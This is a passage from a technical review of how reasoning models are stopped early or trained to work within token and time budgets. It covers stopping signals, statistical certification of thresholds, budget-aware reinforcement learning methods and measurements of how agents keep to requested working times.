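To force answers from five of the reasoning models, Wang and colleagues sent the unfinished trace in a new request with thinking turned off and allowed at most 48 tokens. For the other two, they closed the trace, wrote "Answer:" and allowed 4 tokens. Both limits prevent most leakage, and so most of the extra reasoning that may have helped the models in the interruption study. Across all questions at the 1,500-token budget, Jev led by 2.9 points with the first method and 7.2 with the second. Because the two methods were used on different models, the difference may not be due to the methods.

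Jev's answers at 1,500 tokens cost about 35% as much as full runs, compared with 38% for forced answers. But on four of the tests, the simpler option of running OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna at low reasoning effort was cheaper than every combination of a reasoning model and Jev at this budget, and at least as accurate in 18 of 28 comparisons. The savings are estimates, because the researchers worked from saved traces instead of stopping live runs.

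### Whether the user can tell

A forced answer usually looks finished. In the lottery example, the sentence about having all the elements appeared only in the reasoning trace. The answer had numbered steps, formulas and a boxed result. A reader could find the mistake by checking the last division, but nothing in the wording suggested that the reasoning had stopped early.

The inserted text can make this worse. Han and colleagues' cue is written as the model's own statement that it has enough information, but they chose where to insert it without checking whether that was true. An application that showed users this sentence would be misleading them.

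The stop reason may also fail to show that an outside limit ended the reasoning, because the model can finish a forced answer with its usual end token. A program that checks only how the answer ended will then find a natural stop.

A model's stated confidence might reveal that its reasoning was unfinished, but there is little direct evidence for this. Wu and colleagues warn that interrupted models sometimes give wrong answers with high confidence, but they measured accuracy and length, not confidence. In one of their two methods, Wang and colleagues tell the model that its reasoning was cut off and ask for an answer with a confidence from 0 to 100. Comparing those numbers with the share of right answers would be a good test, but their results cover accuracy, cost and response time.

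*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) uses a more precise design to study models that take both images and text. It cuts the reasoning just before a word such as "Wait" or "Hmm", and again after the sentence that contains it. The final answer stays the same, so any change in confidence has to come from the hesitation. The paper argues that these models' stated confidence is independent of their reasoning. If the same is true of forced answers, low stated confidence wouldn't reliably show that the reasoning was unfinished.

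A model's reported confidence may also depend on how much it has written. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) proposes that longer reasoning makes a model's text more consistent with itself, which leads it to report higher confidence whether or not it is right. Stopping the model early might therefore lower its reported confidence even when its answer is no less likely to be correct.

Users can't be expected to notice the gap. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) showed people explanations that left out a step, contradicted themselves or contained an invented claim. When the model's verdict was wrong, participants missed an omission and still trusted or agreed with the model in 35% of cases, compared with 14% for contradictions and 12% for invented claims. These participants could read the explanations, but many applications hide the trace, which gives users even less information for spotting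 a gap.

The program that closes the reasoning trace has a record of the cut, so it can add a notice that the model answered before it had finished reasoning. Users couldn't tell from the notice whether the answer was wrong, but they could decide to check it or let the model continue.

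## Rules for deciding when to stop reasoning

A system that forces answers has to choose when to do it. A stopping rule makes that choice during generation, and most such rules run the same loop:

1. The model reasons until it reaches a checkpoint, such as a paragraph break or the next multiple of 64 tokens.
2. The system computes a signal, a number that should indicate whether more reasoning would change the answer.
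3. If the signal passes a threshold, the system forces an answer. Otherwise, the model continues to the next checkpoint.

A system can't directly observe the expected gain from more computation, so it uses a signal as a substitute and stops reasoning when the signal passes a threshold. If that never happens, the trace continues until the model ends it or it reaches a cap.

Many signals need a short trial answer, which the system forces from a copy of the trace so that the model can still continue the original. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-32B. The model has to find Allen's age in 10 years, given that Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162. Allen is 99 now, so the answer is 109.

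| Reasoning tokens so far | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

The full trace had 1,060 tokens. A rule that stops when two trial answers in a row agree would stop at 128 tokens and return the wrong answer, 99, which is Allen's current age. A rule that needs three in a row would return the right answer, but only at 1,024 tokens. That rule would save almost nothing, because it would stop only 36 tokens early and the seven trial answers take four or five tokens each. On this question, a fixed limit of 512 reasoning tokens would have done better than either rule.

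### Agreement between trial answers

*Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* reports that on math tasks, models typically settle on their final answer after about 60% of their reasoning steps. But the paper identifies this point in hindsight, as the step after which the answer never changes. While the model is still reasoning, a stopping rule can only check whether the answer has changed recently.

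The paper tests three ways to stop. The first stops after several identical trial answers in a row. The second needs no trial answers. It raises the probability of the closing marker, and raises it more when the model strongly favours a few tokens. The third trains a classifier on the model's internal states. The table gives accuracy for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, with the share of tokens saved in brackets.

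| Test | Full reasoning | Agreement | Raised closing marker | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions (factual) | 35.0% | 38.4% (37%) | 38.2% (18%) | 38.0% (48%) |
| GSM8K | 89.4% | 87.6% (18%) | 87.6% (6%) | 86.8% (33%) |
| MATH-500 | 91.0% | 55.0% (75%) | 68.0% (51%) | 90.0% (17%) |
| GPQA-Diamond | 33.3% | 14.1% (76%) | 24.2% (53%) | 30.3% (18%) |
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 13.3% (82%) | 43.3% (71%) | Not reported |

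The abstract claims large savings "with little or no accuracy drop". That matches the results on factual questions and most of the classifier's results, but stopping based on agreement lowered accuracy by 36 points on MATH-500 and 60 on AIME.

Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, explain why stopping when trial answers agree works so badly. They saved complete traces before requesting trial answers at many points in each, so that the tests couldn't affect the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote 1,500 traces on MATH-500, and they looked for the first three matching trial answers without a hedging word such as "wait". Stopping there would have given the right answer 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% for the full traces. On one problem, the model gave 37 as its trial answer ten times in a row and later reached the correct answer, 46.

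Requesting a trial answer forces the model to give one even if it hasn't reached one yet, and it may give the same placeholder each time. To test this, Mo and colleagues requested trial answers from the same unfinished traces using two different wordings. The two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% of the time in the final third. Two annotators also examined 134 cases in which the trial answers agreed on a wrong result, and judged that the model had settled on that answer in only about a quarter of them.

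Trial answers from a single trace all build on the same earlier text, so they can agree by repeating the same mistake. Agreement between separately sampled traces is better evidence that an answer is correct, because a mistake in one trace needn't appear in the others.

The obvious fix is to require more matching answers, but that uses up the savings:

| Matching trial answers required | Tokens saved | Stops on an answer the model later abandoned |
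|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 60% |
| 12 | 32% | 10.6% |
| 24 | 13% | 7.0% |
| 30 | 8% | 7.2% |

When the rule required 12 matching answers, it stopped 216 times on an answer that the model would later have changed. In 155 of these cases, the model would have gone on to the right answer. In 45, it would have switched from one wrong answer to another, and in 16, stopping early kept a right answer that the model would have abandoned.

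These results are for agreement used alone. PUMA, a method from Mo and colleagues, checks agreement only after a detector finds that new reasoning steps repeat earlier ones. It removed about a quarter of the tokens without losing accuracy.

### Confidence and entropy

A trial answer also comes with probabilities. If it consists of the tokens a₁ to a_L, the usual confidence score is

C = exp( (1/L) · ∑ᵢ log p(aᵢ | trace, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁) )

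One rule for stopping uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is about 0.88 for three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95. DEER, a widely tested method, computes this kind of score at natural breaks in the reasoning and stops if the score is high enough.

Another signal, the entropy of the first answer token, takes less compute because the system needs the model's probabilities for only one token and doesn't have to generate an answer. Entropy, −∑ p log p over the vocabulary, measures how widely the model spreads its probability. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while a split of 95% to 5% gives 0.20. But one token may not be enough, because a model that writes numbers digit by digit can put nearly all its probability on a first digit of 3 while still splitting it between 340 and 390.

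In the tests by Mo and colleagues, stopping based on confidence worked much better than stopping based on agreement. At a saving of 28%, the confidence rule DEER lost 0.5 points of accuracy, while the best agreement rule lost 6.0. At 33%, DEER lost 2.0 points and the best agreement rule lost 8.3.

### Classifiers on internal states

The numbers a model's layers compute for each token may contain information about the state of the reasoning that doesn't appear in the text. Learn-to-Stop, the classifier in *Answer Convergence*, reads the last layer's numbers at the end of each sentence and keeps a running memory of earlier ones. *TERMINATOR* (2026) adds a transformer layer with an output that predicts whether to stop. The added layer starts as a copy of the model's final layer. *TERMINATOR*'s tests use Qwen3 and Ministral 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

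*Thought calibration* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses simpler linear classifiers. The method splits the trace into steps, averages the last layer's activations over each step, compresses the result to 256 numbers, and averages each classifier's predictions over ten steps. In one example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B first reached the right answer at step 38 of 48, and the predicted probability that this answer would stay the same was 0.72. That probability fell to 0.48 when the model wrote text questioning its work, then rose to 0.98 when the model confirmed the answer at step 41.

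Such a classifier learns to stop at the points its training labels mark as safe. Learn-to-Stop labels a point as safe if the trial answer stays the same from there through the final answer. Training therefore needs no answer key, but the classifier also learns to stop when the model has settled on a wrong answer. Dong and colleagues train a small classifier on eight features, including the token count, the confidence of the trial answer, and how often that answer has appeared. They label a point as safe if the trial answer is right or if full reasoning would fail anyway. On GSM8K and MATH-500 with the Qwen3 models, this increased token savings by 4 to 10 percentage points over labelling only right answers as safe.

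### What the signals cost

Trial answers take little compute if the system can reuse its stored computations for the trace. Dong and colleagues ended each trial answer at the first line break, so the answers averaged 4 to 11 tokens. Testing at up to 14 checkpoints added 0.8% to 7.2% to the number of reasoning tokens.

Through an API without such storage, the program has to resend the trace for every trial answer and again to resume the reasoning. For the question about Allen's age, a rule that stops at 768 tokens after six trial answers has the model write 796 tokens and the program resend 3,328 tokens of earlier reasoning. If input tokens cost a quarter as much as output tokens, the resent reasoning costs as much as another 832 output tokens. The total of 1,628 is well above the 1,065 for full reasoning, even without counting the prompt. A fixed limit of 512 tokens needs only one request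 for an answer and costs 645.

With a classifier on the model's internal states, the system generates one answer at the end instead of repeated trial answers. Adding one layer to the 36 in Qwen3-8B increases computation by roughly 3% for each token that layer reads. But the operator needs access to the internal states, which commercial APIs don't provide, and must collect training data for each model.

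### Certifying a threshold

A threshold of 0.9 on a confidence score doesn't mean that 90% of the answers will be right. The relation between threshold and error rate differs between signals, models and tasks, so an operator has to measure it. Learn-then-Test, a general statistical method, turns such measurements into a guarantee:

1. The operator defines an error and sets a limit α on its rate and a small probability δ that the guarantee fails.
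2. The operator collects n calibration questions, separate from any training data, and counts the errors that a threshold causes on them.
3. The test starts from the assumption that the threshold is unsafe, meaning that its true error rate is above α.
4. If such a low count would be unlikely under that assumption, the operator certifies the threshold.

For a threshold with k errors in n questions, p = P[Bin(n, α) ≤ k] is the probability of at most k errors when the true error rate is exactly α. The threshold passes if p ≤ δ.

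A simpler but stricter test uses Hoeffding's inequality. For a single threshold fixed in advance, the true error rate is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no higher than the observed rate plus a margin of

√( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

With 500 calibration questions and 95% confidence, the margin is √(ln 20 / 1000), or about 0.055. To certify an error rate of at most 10%, the operator must therefore observe a rate of at most about 4.5%, or 22 errors. The binomial test allows 38 because it uses the exact distribution of the number of errors instead of a bound that holds for any loss between 0 and 1.

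Conformal risk control, a related method, gives a weaker guarantee and so allows more errors. It keeps the error rate below the limit on average over many possible calibration sets, provided the loss can't rise as the threshold becomes more cautious. In the same example, it would allow 49 errors. However, the operator has only one calibration set, and the threshold chosen from it may produce an error rate above the 10% limit.

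### Trying many thresholds

The 95% applies to one threshold chosen before looking at the calibration results. An operator who tests 100 thresholds and picks the one that saves the most has 100 chances to mistake an unsafe threshold for a safe one. Mo and colleagues saw this effect when they tested 3,520 agreement rules against standards fixed in advance. On one set of questions, 478 rules met at least one standard, but none did on the separate set reserved for choosing a rule.

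One correction divides δ by the number of thresholds. With 100 thresholds, δ falls from 0.05 to 0.0005 and the Hoeffding margin rises to about 0.087. At most 6 errors in 500 are then acceptable, instead of 22.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids this penalty. The operator orders the thresholds in advance from the most cautious to the least, tests each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. Suppose confidence thresholds of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 cause 3, 12, 25 and 21 errors. With a limit of 22, the first two pass and the third fails, so the operator can use 0.95. The operator can't use 0.85, even though its count is below the limit, because testing stopped at 0.90. The method works because an unsafe threshold can pass only if the first unsafe one in the order passes, and the chance of that is at most δ.

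The choice of test has a large effect on savings. With an error limit of 5%, Dong and colleagues' classifier saved an average of 22.7% of tokens using the binomial test and fixed-sequence testing. It saved 13.8% when δ was divided among all thresholds instead, and 0.9% with Hoeffding's inequality and fixed-sequence testing. At this limit, Hoeffding's inequality requires 600 calibration questions to certify even a threshold that makes no errors, and most of their experiments had fewer.

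Wu, Zhou and colleagues use fixed-sequence testing with their classifiers. Their main version counts an error when the answer at the stopping point differs from the answer after full reasoning. They trained on 500 difficult math and science questions, calibrated on 450 and tested on 50, and report up to 60% fewer reasoning tokens with no loss of accuracy. On AIME, GPQA-Diamond and MATH-500, which they did not use for calibration, the reduction was at most 20%, and in the worst case the rule was only as efficient as a plain token cap. They cut fixed-format answers to 200 characters to keep the model from reasoning further in them.

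A version trained to predict correctness was overconfident. Its calibration relies on the assumption that the model will eventually solve every question, but the model never solved some of the test questions.

### Learned rules against a fixed budget

Most studies compare a stopping rule with full reasoning. Dong and colleagues also compare their classifier with the simplest alternative, which stops reasoning at the same token limit for every question and then forces an answer. They count a question as lost if full reasoning gives the right answer and stopping early gives a wrong one, and they certify that both methods lose at most 5% of all questions. The table shows results for Qwen3-32B when trial answers reuse stored computations.

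| Test | Tokens saved: fixed budget | Tokens saved: agreement | Tokens saved: classifier | Accuracy: full reasoning | Accuracy: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 33.6% | 23.8% | 50.6% | 96.8% | 93.9% |
| MATH-500 | 18.3% | 13.7% | 28.7% | 93.8% | 91.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | 33.4% | 26.8% | 19.2% | 82.3% | 79.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4.7% | 8.8% | 19.2% | 63.0% | 62.3% |

Across 15 combinations of model and test, the fixed budget saved 20.5% on average and the classifier 22.7%. The classifier did best where questions needed very different amounts of reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, the Qwen3 models reached some right answers only after 6,000 tokens or more, so a fixed budget had to be high to be safe for every question, while the classifier could stop earlier on questions that needed less reasoning.

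On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, the models got 18% to 41% of the questions wrong even with full reasoning. Early stopping can't lower accuracy on these questions. The fixed budget cuts short every long trace among them, but the classifier has to recognise such a question before it can stop the reasoning.

Rules that use a single signal rarely save more than the fixed budget. Agreement saved less than the fixed budget in 14 of the 15 combinations, and choosing among four signals, including confidence and entropy, saved less in 13. A model is sometimes confident in a wrong answer that it would later correct, so a rule that may lose only 5% of questions needs such a cautious threshold that it seldom stops early.

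This doesn't contradict DEER's good results against agreement, since a signal can work better than agreement but worse than a well-chosen budget. Dong and colleagues also tested confidence at fixed checkpoints rather than at the natural breaks DEER uses, so their results don't show how DEER itself would rank.

The better choice also depends on the error limit and the price of input. In 8 of the 15 combinations, the better method changed at least once as the limit rose from 5% to 20%. When repeated input cost a quarter as much as output, the fixed budget beat the classifier with 14 checkpoints in every case. An operator can certify both methods on the same calibration questions, splitting δ between them, and use the cheaper one. With stored computations, this saved 23.7% on average, slightly more than using either method throughout.

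### An average over similar questions

A certified error rate is an average over all the questions a service handles. A service with 900 easy questions and 100 hard ones can make errors on half of the hard ones and none of the easy ones and still meet a 5% limit.

The guarantee also assumes that future questions come from the same distribution as the calibration questions. Dong and colleagues calibrated rules on one test and used them on another, in 44 pairings. Both the fixed budget and the classifier exceeded the 5% limit in 18 of them. Moving from short problems to long ones caused most of the failures. With Qwen3-8B, a fixed budget calibrated on GSM8K lost 22.6% of MATH-500 questions, and the classifier lost 21.6%. Recalibrating on the new test brought the average loss below 5% in every pairing, but this requires at least 59 questions with known answers, even if the rule makes no errors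 on them.

An operator can't detect such a shift from the answers alone, because the rule stops the model before it produces the answers needed for comparison. To detect it, the operator has to let the model finish its reasoning on a sample of questions with known answers.

A low certified rate doesn't mean that most answers are right, either. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was right 58.9% of the time with full reasoning and 57.3% with the classifier. The classifier met the 5% limit although nearly 43% of the answers were wrong. Neither a test for lost questions nor a test for changed answers counts an error when a model settles confidently on a wrong answer that full reasoning would keep.

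### Giving up on hard questions

Stopping only when confidence is high saves little compute on questions the model can't solve, since its confidence may never reach the threshold. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) adds a second, lower threshold, and the system also stops if confidence falls below it.

The lower threshold rises as the model uses up its budget, because low confidence is normal at the start. If B is the token budget and ω is the number of tokens used so far, the minimum confidence for continuing is

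λ(ω) = l + (u − l) / (1 + e^(−c(ω − sB)))

where l and u are the lowest and highest values, c sets how steeply the curve rises, and s sets where it rises. With l = 0, u = 0.9, c = 0.001, s = 0.5 and a budget of 10,000 tokens, the model needs a confidence of about 0.04 after 2,000 tokens, 0.45 after 5,000 and 0.86 after 8,000.

The researchers tested Qwen3-8B on mixtures of AIME and GPQA questions, which they sorted by whether the model could solve them with the full budget. When three quarters were solvable, the lower threshold added little. When half or more were unsolvable, many traces ran to the limit with the upper threshold alone, and adding the lower one gave similar accuracy with fewer tokens. Reasoning stopped at the upper threshold on most solvable questions and at the lower threshold on most unsolvable ones.

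One stopping rule limits two kinds of error separately. Stopping at the upper threshold with a wrong answer counts as a full error. The loss for giving up is the share of the remaining steps, including the current one, at which the model would have had the right answer. Suppose the system gives up at step 6 of 10 and the model would have found the answer only at step 10. The loss is then 1/5, even though the user misses out on the whole answer. A 5% limit on this loss can therefore allow the system to give up on more than 5% of questions that the model would have solved.

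The lower threshold can also raise the error rate among answers that reach the upper one. Suppose 100 questions would end at the upper threshold with 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones. If the system gives up early on 30 of the 90 and none of the 10, the error rate among the remaining answers rises from 10% to 14%. Wang, Suresh and colleagues consider this likely only if the lower threshold fails badly, for example after a large change in the questions. But they found that a lower threshold calibrated on short traces controlled errors poorly on long ones.

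The formal guarantee also has a gap, because the experiments involve choosing among several signals and thresholds, while the Hoeffding margin they use is meant for a single choice fixed in advance. If errors change in only one direction with the threshold, as the paper assumes, searching over thresholds for one signal needs no correction, but choosing among signals does. Error rates on held-out questions still mostly stayed below their limits. The main check used only 50 calibration questions, which gives a margin of 17 percentage points at 95% confidence, too wide to certify a limit as low as 5%.

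Giving up is useful only if the system can return something other than an answer, because an answer forced at the lower threshold is only a guess. Wang, Suresh and colleagues let the system abstain and score each abstention as wrong. On a test with four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, so abstaining scores worse on average than guessing. An application could return a separate "no answer reached" status and offer to continue the reasoning or pass the question to a stronger model.

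## Training and instructing models to work within a budget

Besides applying a stopping rule from outside the model, a developer can state the budget in the prompt or train the model to work within one.

### Stated budgets and effort settings

The simplest way to set a token budget is to ask the model to keep to one. TALE-EP, a prompting method whose wording appears in *Thinking with Reasoning Skills* (2026), first asks the model to estimate the fewest tokens it needs for a complete and accurate response, then asks it to solve the question step by step in fewer tokens than that.

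Models follow requested token budgets loosely. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gave Qwen3-8B different reasoning budgets on GSM8K. The model used 433 tokens when asked for 256 (69% too many) and 735 when asked for 1,024 (28% too few). Quadrupling the requested budget raised the actual length by only 70%, and accuracy stayed flat. GSM8K is easy for this model, so a larger budget might help more on harder problems.

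*Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) reports the same for programming tasks and, like *s1*, got better control by closing the trace from outside.

OpenAI's effort setting has up to seven levels, from "none" to "max", depending on the model, but a level doesn't specify a number of tokens.

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a setting that lets developers give an agent a token total for a whole task. Anthropic's server then inserts a running countdown into the conversation. In one example with a budget of 100,000 tokens, the model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a tool call, reads a 2,800-token result, and writes another 4,000 tokens, which leaves 88,200. The program resends earlier messages with each request, but they count only once.

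This budget is advisory. Claude may exceed it to finish an action that would be more disruptive to interrupt, such as rebooking a flight. Only the separate cap on each request cuts the output off. The smallest budget Anthropic accepts is 20,000 tokens, so the setting isn't useful for short answers. The guide gives no figures for how closely Claude keeps to its budgets.

### How well agents keep time

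In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) measured how closely agents follow a requested working time. They ran each agent on 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, at three durations per task. They told the agents to work for the full time requested, which ranged from about a minute to 60 hours, and let them check a clock. The table compares Anthropic's Fable 5.1 with two OpenAI models.

| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
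|---|---|---|---|
| Ended within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Ended earlier | 55% | 13% | 3% |
| Ended later | 41% | 48% | 34% |
| Typical factor by which the time was off | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Increase in running time for a 16-fold longer request | 1.9-fold | 5.0-fold | 12.1-fold |

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, whatever the request, except on open-ended work such as optimising a program. Changing the model affected the results much more than changing the software around it.

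An agent can meet a one-hour deadline by finishing early, but it can't follow an instruction to work for a full hour that way. For a budget, overruns matter most, and Astra's were mostly small. Even when Astra kept to the time, it often didn't spend all of it on new work. Near the end of 49 of its on-time runs on agent tasks, the agent was still doing new work in 11, rechecking earlier work in 24, and idle after apparently finishing in 14. For nearly two thirds of tasks, the score was the same at the longest duration as at the shortest.

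The agents seem to judge elapsed time from written records. When asked afterwards how long a run had taken, Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps and other time cues from the transcript, the factor rose to 5.4 for Sol and to about 2.6 for Fable and Astra. Short questions caused most of the increase for the two OpenAI models.

*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) points out that a model can't take in new input while it generates text. It could infer the elapsed time only from its token count and some knowledge of its own speed. A clock tool doesn't help until the model calls it. When asked to spend 75 seconds on one question, Fable reasoned for ten minutes before it first checked the clock, and answered after 15 minutes.

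Regularly telling a model how much of its budget remains is more useful than stating the limit once. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) had models negotiate against a deadline. Giving the deadline once didn't reliably make them adapt, but stating the remaining time at every turn changed the outcomes. The wording also matters, because a request to hurry can make a model abandon its reasoning.

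### Why a token budget is not a deadline

Users usually care about how many seconds a response takes, but developers set limits in tokens. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example that 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre GPU and 20 seconds on a consumer one. At those speeds, a 10-second deadline allows 500 tokens on the faster machine and 100 on the slower one.

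The speed at which a model generates tokens can change with the number of other users and with network delays. Tools further weaken the relation between tokens and time. A test suite that runs for ten minutes and returns "all tests passed" uses only a few tokens of the budget.

A developer with a real deadline can measure how many tokens per second the system generates when it is slow, and use that rate to set the budget. The program also needs a timer that closes the trace early enough to leave time for the answer.

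### Rewarding answers at every budget

Training can make a model more useful when its output is cut short. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a question, a program scores them, and training raises the probability of the tokens in the better attempts. Usually the program scores only the answer after the full trace, so training does not reward the model for reaching a usable answer early.

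AnytimeReasoner, which Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, introduced, changes what the program scores. It samples a thinking budget, cuts the trace there, and rewards the answer that the model gives from the shortened trace. If the possible budgets are b₁ to bₘ and budget bⱼ has probability Pⱼ, the expected reward for a trace z is

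J(z) = ∑ⱼ Pⱼ · r(z cut at bⱼ)

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In practice, the system scores every trace at all the budgets and takes the weighted sum, which gives the same expected value as sampling one.

Suppose the budget is equally likely to be 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. A trace that supports the right answer from 2,000 tokens on scores 0.75, while one that supports it only at 8,000 scores 0.25. Training on full traces alone would give both a score of 1.

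The probabilities determine how much an early answer is worth. For example, a trace might support the right answer at 2,000 and 4,000 tokens but a wrong one at 8,000. If the probabilities are equal, it scores 0.5, twice as much as the late trace, even though its final answer is wrong. If the probabilities are proportional to the budgets, it scores 0.40 and the late trace scores 0.53.

### Budget-relative policy optimisation

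Training also assigns credit to the tokens in a trace by giving each one an advantage, which is the reward that followed minus a baseline. The baseline is roughly the reward expected anyway. A positive advantage makes the token more likely in future. GRPO, the standard method that Qi and colleagues compare against, uses the average score of a group of attempts at the same question as the baseline and gives every token in an attempt the same advantage.

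Budget-relative policy optimisation (BRPO) computes the advantage for each stretch between two budgets. The reward for a token includes only the budgets still to come, because the token can't affect an answer drawn before it. The baseline combines two estimates:

V = ((j − 1)/m) · V₁ + ((m − j + 1)/m) · V₂

Here m is the number of budgets and j is the position of the next one. V₁ is the total probability of the remaining budgets multiplied by a weighted average of the same trace's scores at earlier budgets, with more weight on recent ones. V₂ is the average remaining reward of all the traces in the group. At the start there are no earlier scores, so only V₂ counts, and V₁ gains weight as the trace grows.

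The table shows the advantages if the group consists of the early and late traces, and each score in V₁ has half the weight of the one after it.

| Tokens | Early trace: remaining reward | Early trace: advantage | Late trace: remaining reward | Late trace: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1,001 to 2,000 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.25 | −0.13 |
| 2,001 to 4,000 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
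| 4,001 to 8,000 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

In both traces, the stretch where the model found the answer gets the largest advantage. The text after 4,000 tokens in the early trace gets almost no advantage. GRPO on full traces would get no training signal from this pair, because both score 1, the same as the average.

Qi and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on about 40,000 math problems with budgets of 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. They then tested it on five sets of math problems, including AIME and MATH-500, at budgets from 0 to 8,000 tokens. On average, their version beat one trained with GRPO at every budget. Giving each training budget an equal probability worked best at small budgets, while at large budgets the probabilities made little difference. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gain in accuracy averaged over the budgets was at most about 5 points.

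A version whose reasoning was rewarded only at 8,000 tokens also beat GRPO at every budget, so part of the improvement does not come from rewarding early answers. This version still used BRPO and practised writing answers from traces cut at all four budgets. Adding only this answer practice to GRPO clearly raised accuracy, so some of the weakness of forced answers seems to come from a lack of practice in writing them.

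These results are averages over questions, and the reward doesn't guarantee that a trace keeps a correct answer after reaching it. The method also requires answers that a program can check with little compute.

### Separate allowances and target lengths

Elastic Reasoning gives the reasoning trace and the answer separate budgets during training. When the trace reaches its limit, the system ends it and the model answers within the answer's budget. The model therefore practices answering from unfinished reasoning, which it doesn't do if a developer splits the budget without training.

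L1, which Aggarwal and Welleck introduced in 2025, trains a model to follow a length stated in the prompt. One version of its reward is

reward = correctness − α · |target length − actual length|

Suppose α is 0.0003 and the target is 1,000 tokens. A correct answer after 2,000 tokens gets a reward of 0.7, and a wrong answer after exactly 1,000 gets 0. The system needs the budget before the model starts, as with a contract algorithm. A model trained with AnytimeReasoner doesn't need a budget in advance, and the system can extend the budget later without starting again.

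Qi and colleagues compared their reward with a penalty modelled on L1. The penalty lowers the reward for a right answer as the trace grows, by up to 0.2 at 8,000 tokens. It shortened the traces but reduced accuracy and made training unstable. The penalty had no target length, so the comparison doesn't test how well L1 follows a stated budget.

### Changing the budget during training

Rahman, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking*, adjust the budgets as the model improves. Their method, BACR, sorts problems into difficulty groups and tracks the share ρ that the model solves in each. With their settings and an initial mean of 1,500 tokens, the mean budget for a group is

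1,500 · (1 − 0.6ρ) + 0.3 · (1 − ρ) · 4,096

A group that the model solves 90% of the time gets about 810 tokens, and one that it solves 20% of the time gets about 2,300. BACR also draws problems in proportion to ρ(1 − ρ), so it favours problems the model solves about half the time. The model receives the budget as an extra input at every layer.

On the MATH test with a budget of 512 tokens, BACR scored 52.7%, compared with 48.6% for AnytimeReasoner and 49.8% for HAPO, the best of the other methods. At 4,096 tokens, its lead over AnytimeReasoner was 1.7 points. The gain of "up to 8.3%" reported in the abstract is a difference of two problems out of 24 from AIME.

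There are other reasons for caution. The paper states that BACR's 61.5% at 1,024 tokens "surpasses" GRPO's 62.4% at 2,048, although 61.5% is lower. It also describes AnytimeReasoner as needing separate models for reasoning and answering, but Qi and colleagues typically use one model for both. The researchers ran the comparison methods themselves, so their version of AnytimeReasoner may not match the original.

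### Answers that are partly right

A math answer is right or wrong, so accuracy can't show whether an interrupted model has a rough version of the solution. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) includes trip planning, which it scores by the share of constraints that an itinerary satisfies. Suppose a traveller wants to visit three cities in ten days, with three days in Lisbon, four in Madrid and three in Paris. That makes five constraints: the number of cities, the total length and the three stays. A plan that swaps the lengths of the Lisbon and Madrid stays satisfies the other three constraints and scores 60%.

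This is closer to the graded quality that anytime algorithms rely on, but an itinerary that scores 60% can still break the user's requirements, and may be useless to a traveller with a fixed appointment in Madrid. A route planner's early results, by contrast, are valid routes that are longer than necessary.

Zhang and colleagues cut each planning trace at 100 to 800 tokens, and each AIME or GPQA trace at 200 to 1,600. They sent the shortened trace back to the model for an answer. To summarise the results, they define the Anytime Index:

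Index = ∑ₜ ½(Q*ₜ + Q*ₜ₊₁)(bₜ₊₁ − bₜ) / ((b_T − b₁) · Q_max)

Q*ₜ is the best average score at any budget up to bₜ, b_T is the largest budget, and Q_max is the best score any method could reach. A model that scores well at small budgets gets a higher index than one that reaches the same score only at the largest budgets.

Because the index uses the best score so far, it never falls when more reasoning makes answers worse. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, GPT-OSS-120B scored 44.3% on GPQA at the largest budget, below its average of 51.5% over all budgets, yet its index was 63.8%. Five of the seven models scored lower on GPQA at the largest budget than on average, but only two did on trip planning. An operator who knows how a model's score changes with budget can stop it at the best budget, but the index overstates the performance users get if the model runs until something interrupts it.

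The paper also tests a prompting method for improving early answers without training. For each budget, the prompt shows one good and one poor trace of the same length, with their scores. At the largest budget, this raised GPT-OSS-120B from 36.7% to 79.5% on trip planning and Grok-3 from 74.7% to 90.2%. Grok-3's results on AIME and GPQA changed by less than a point. The model generates the example traces itself, but scoring them requires an answer key or a checking program.

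### Attempts that hit the cap during training

Reinforcement learning normally runs under a token cap, and the treatment of truncated attempts affects how the model later writes. There are several options:

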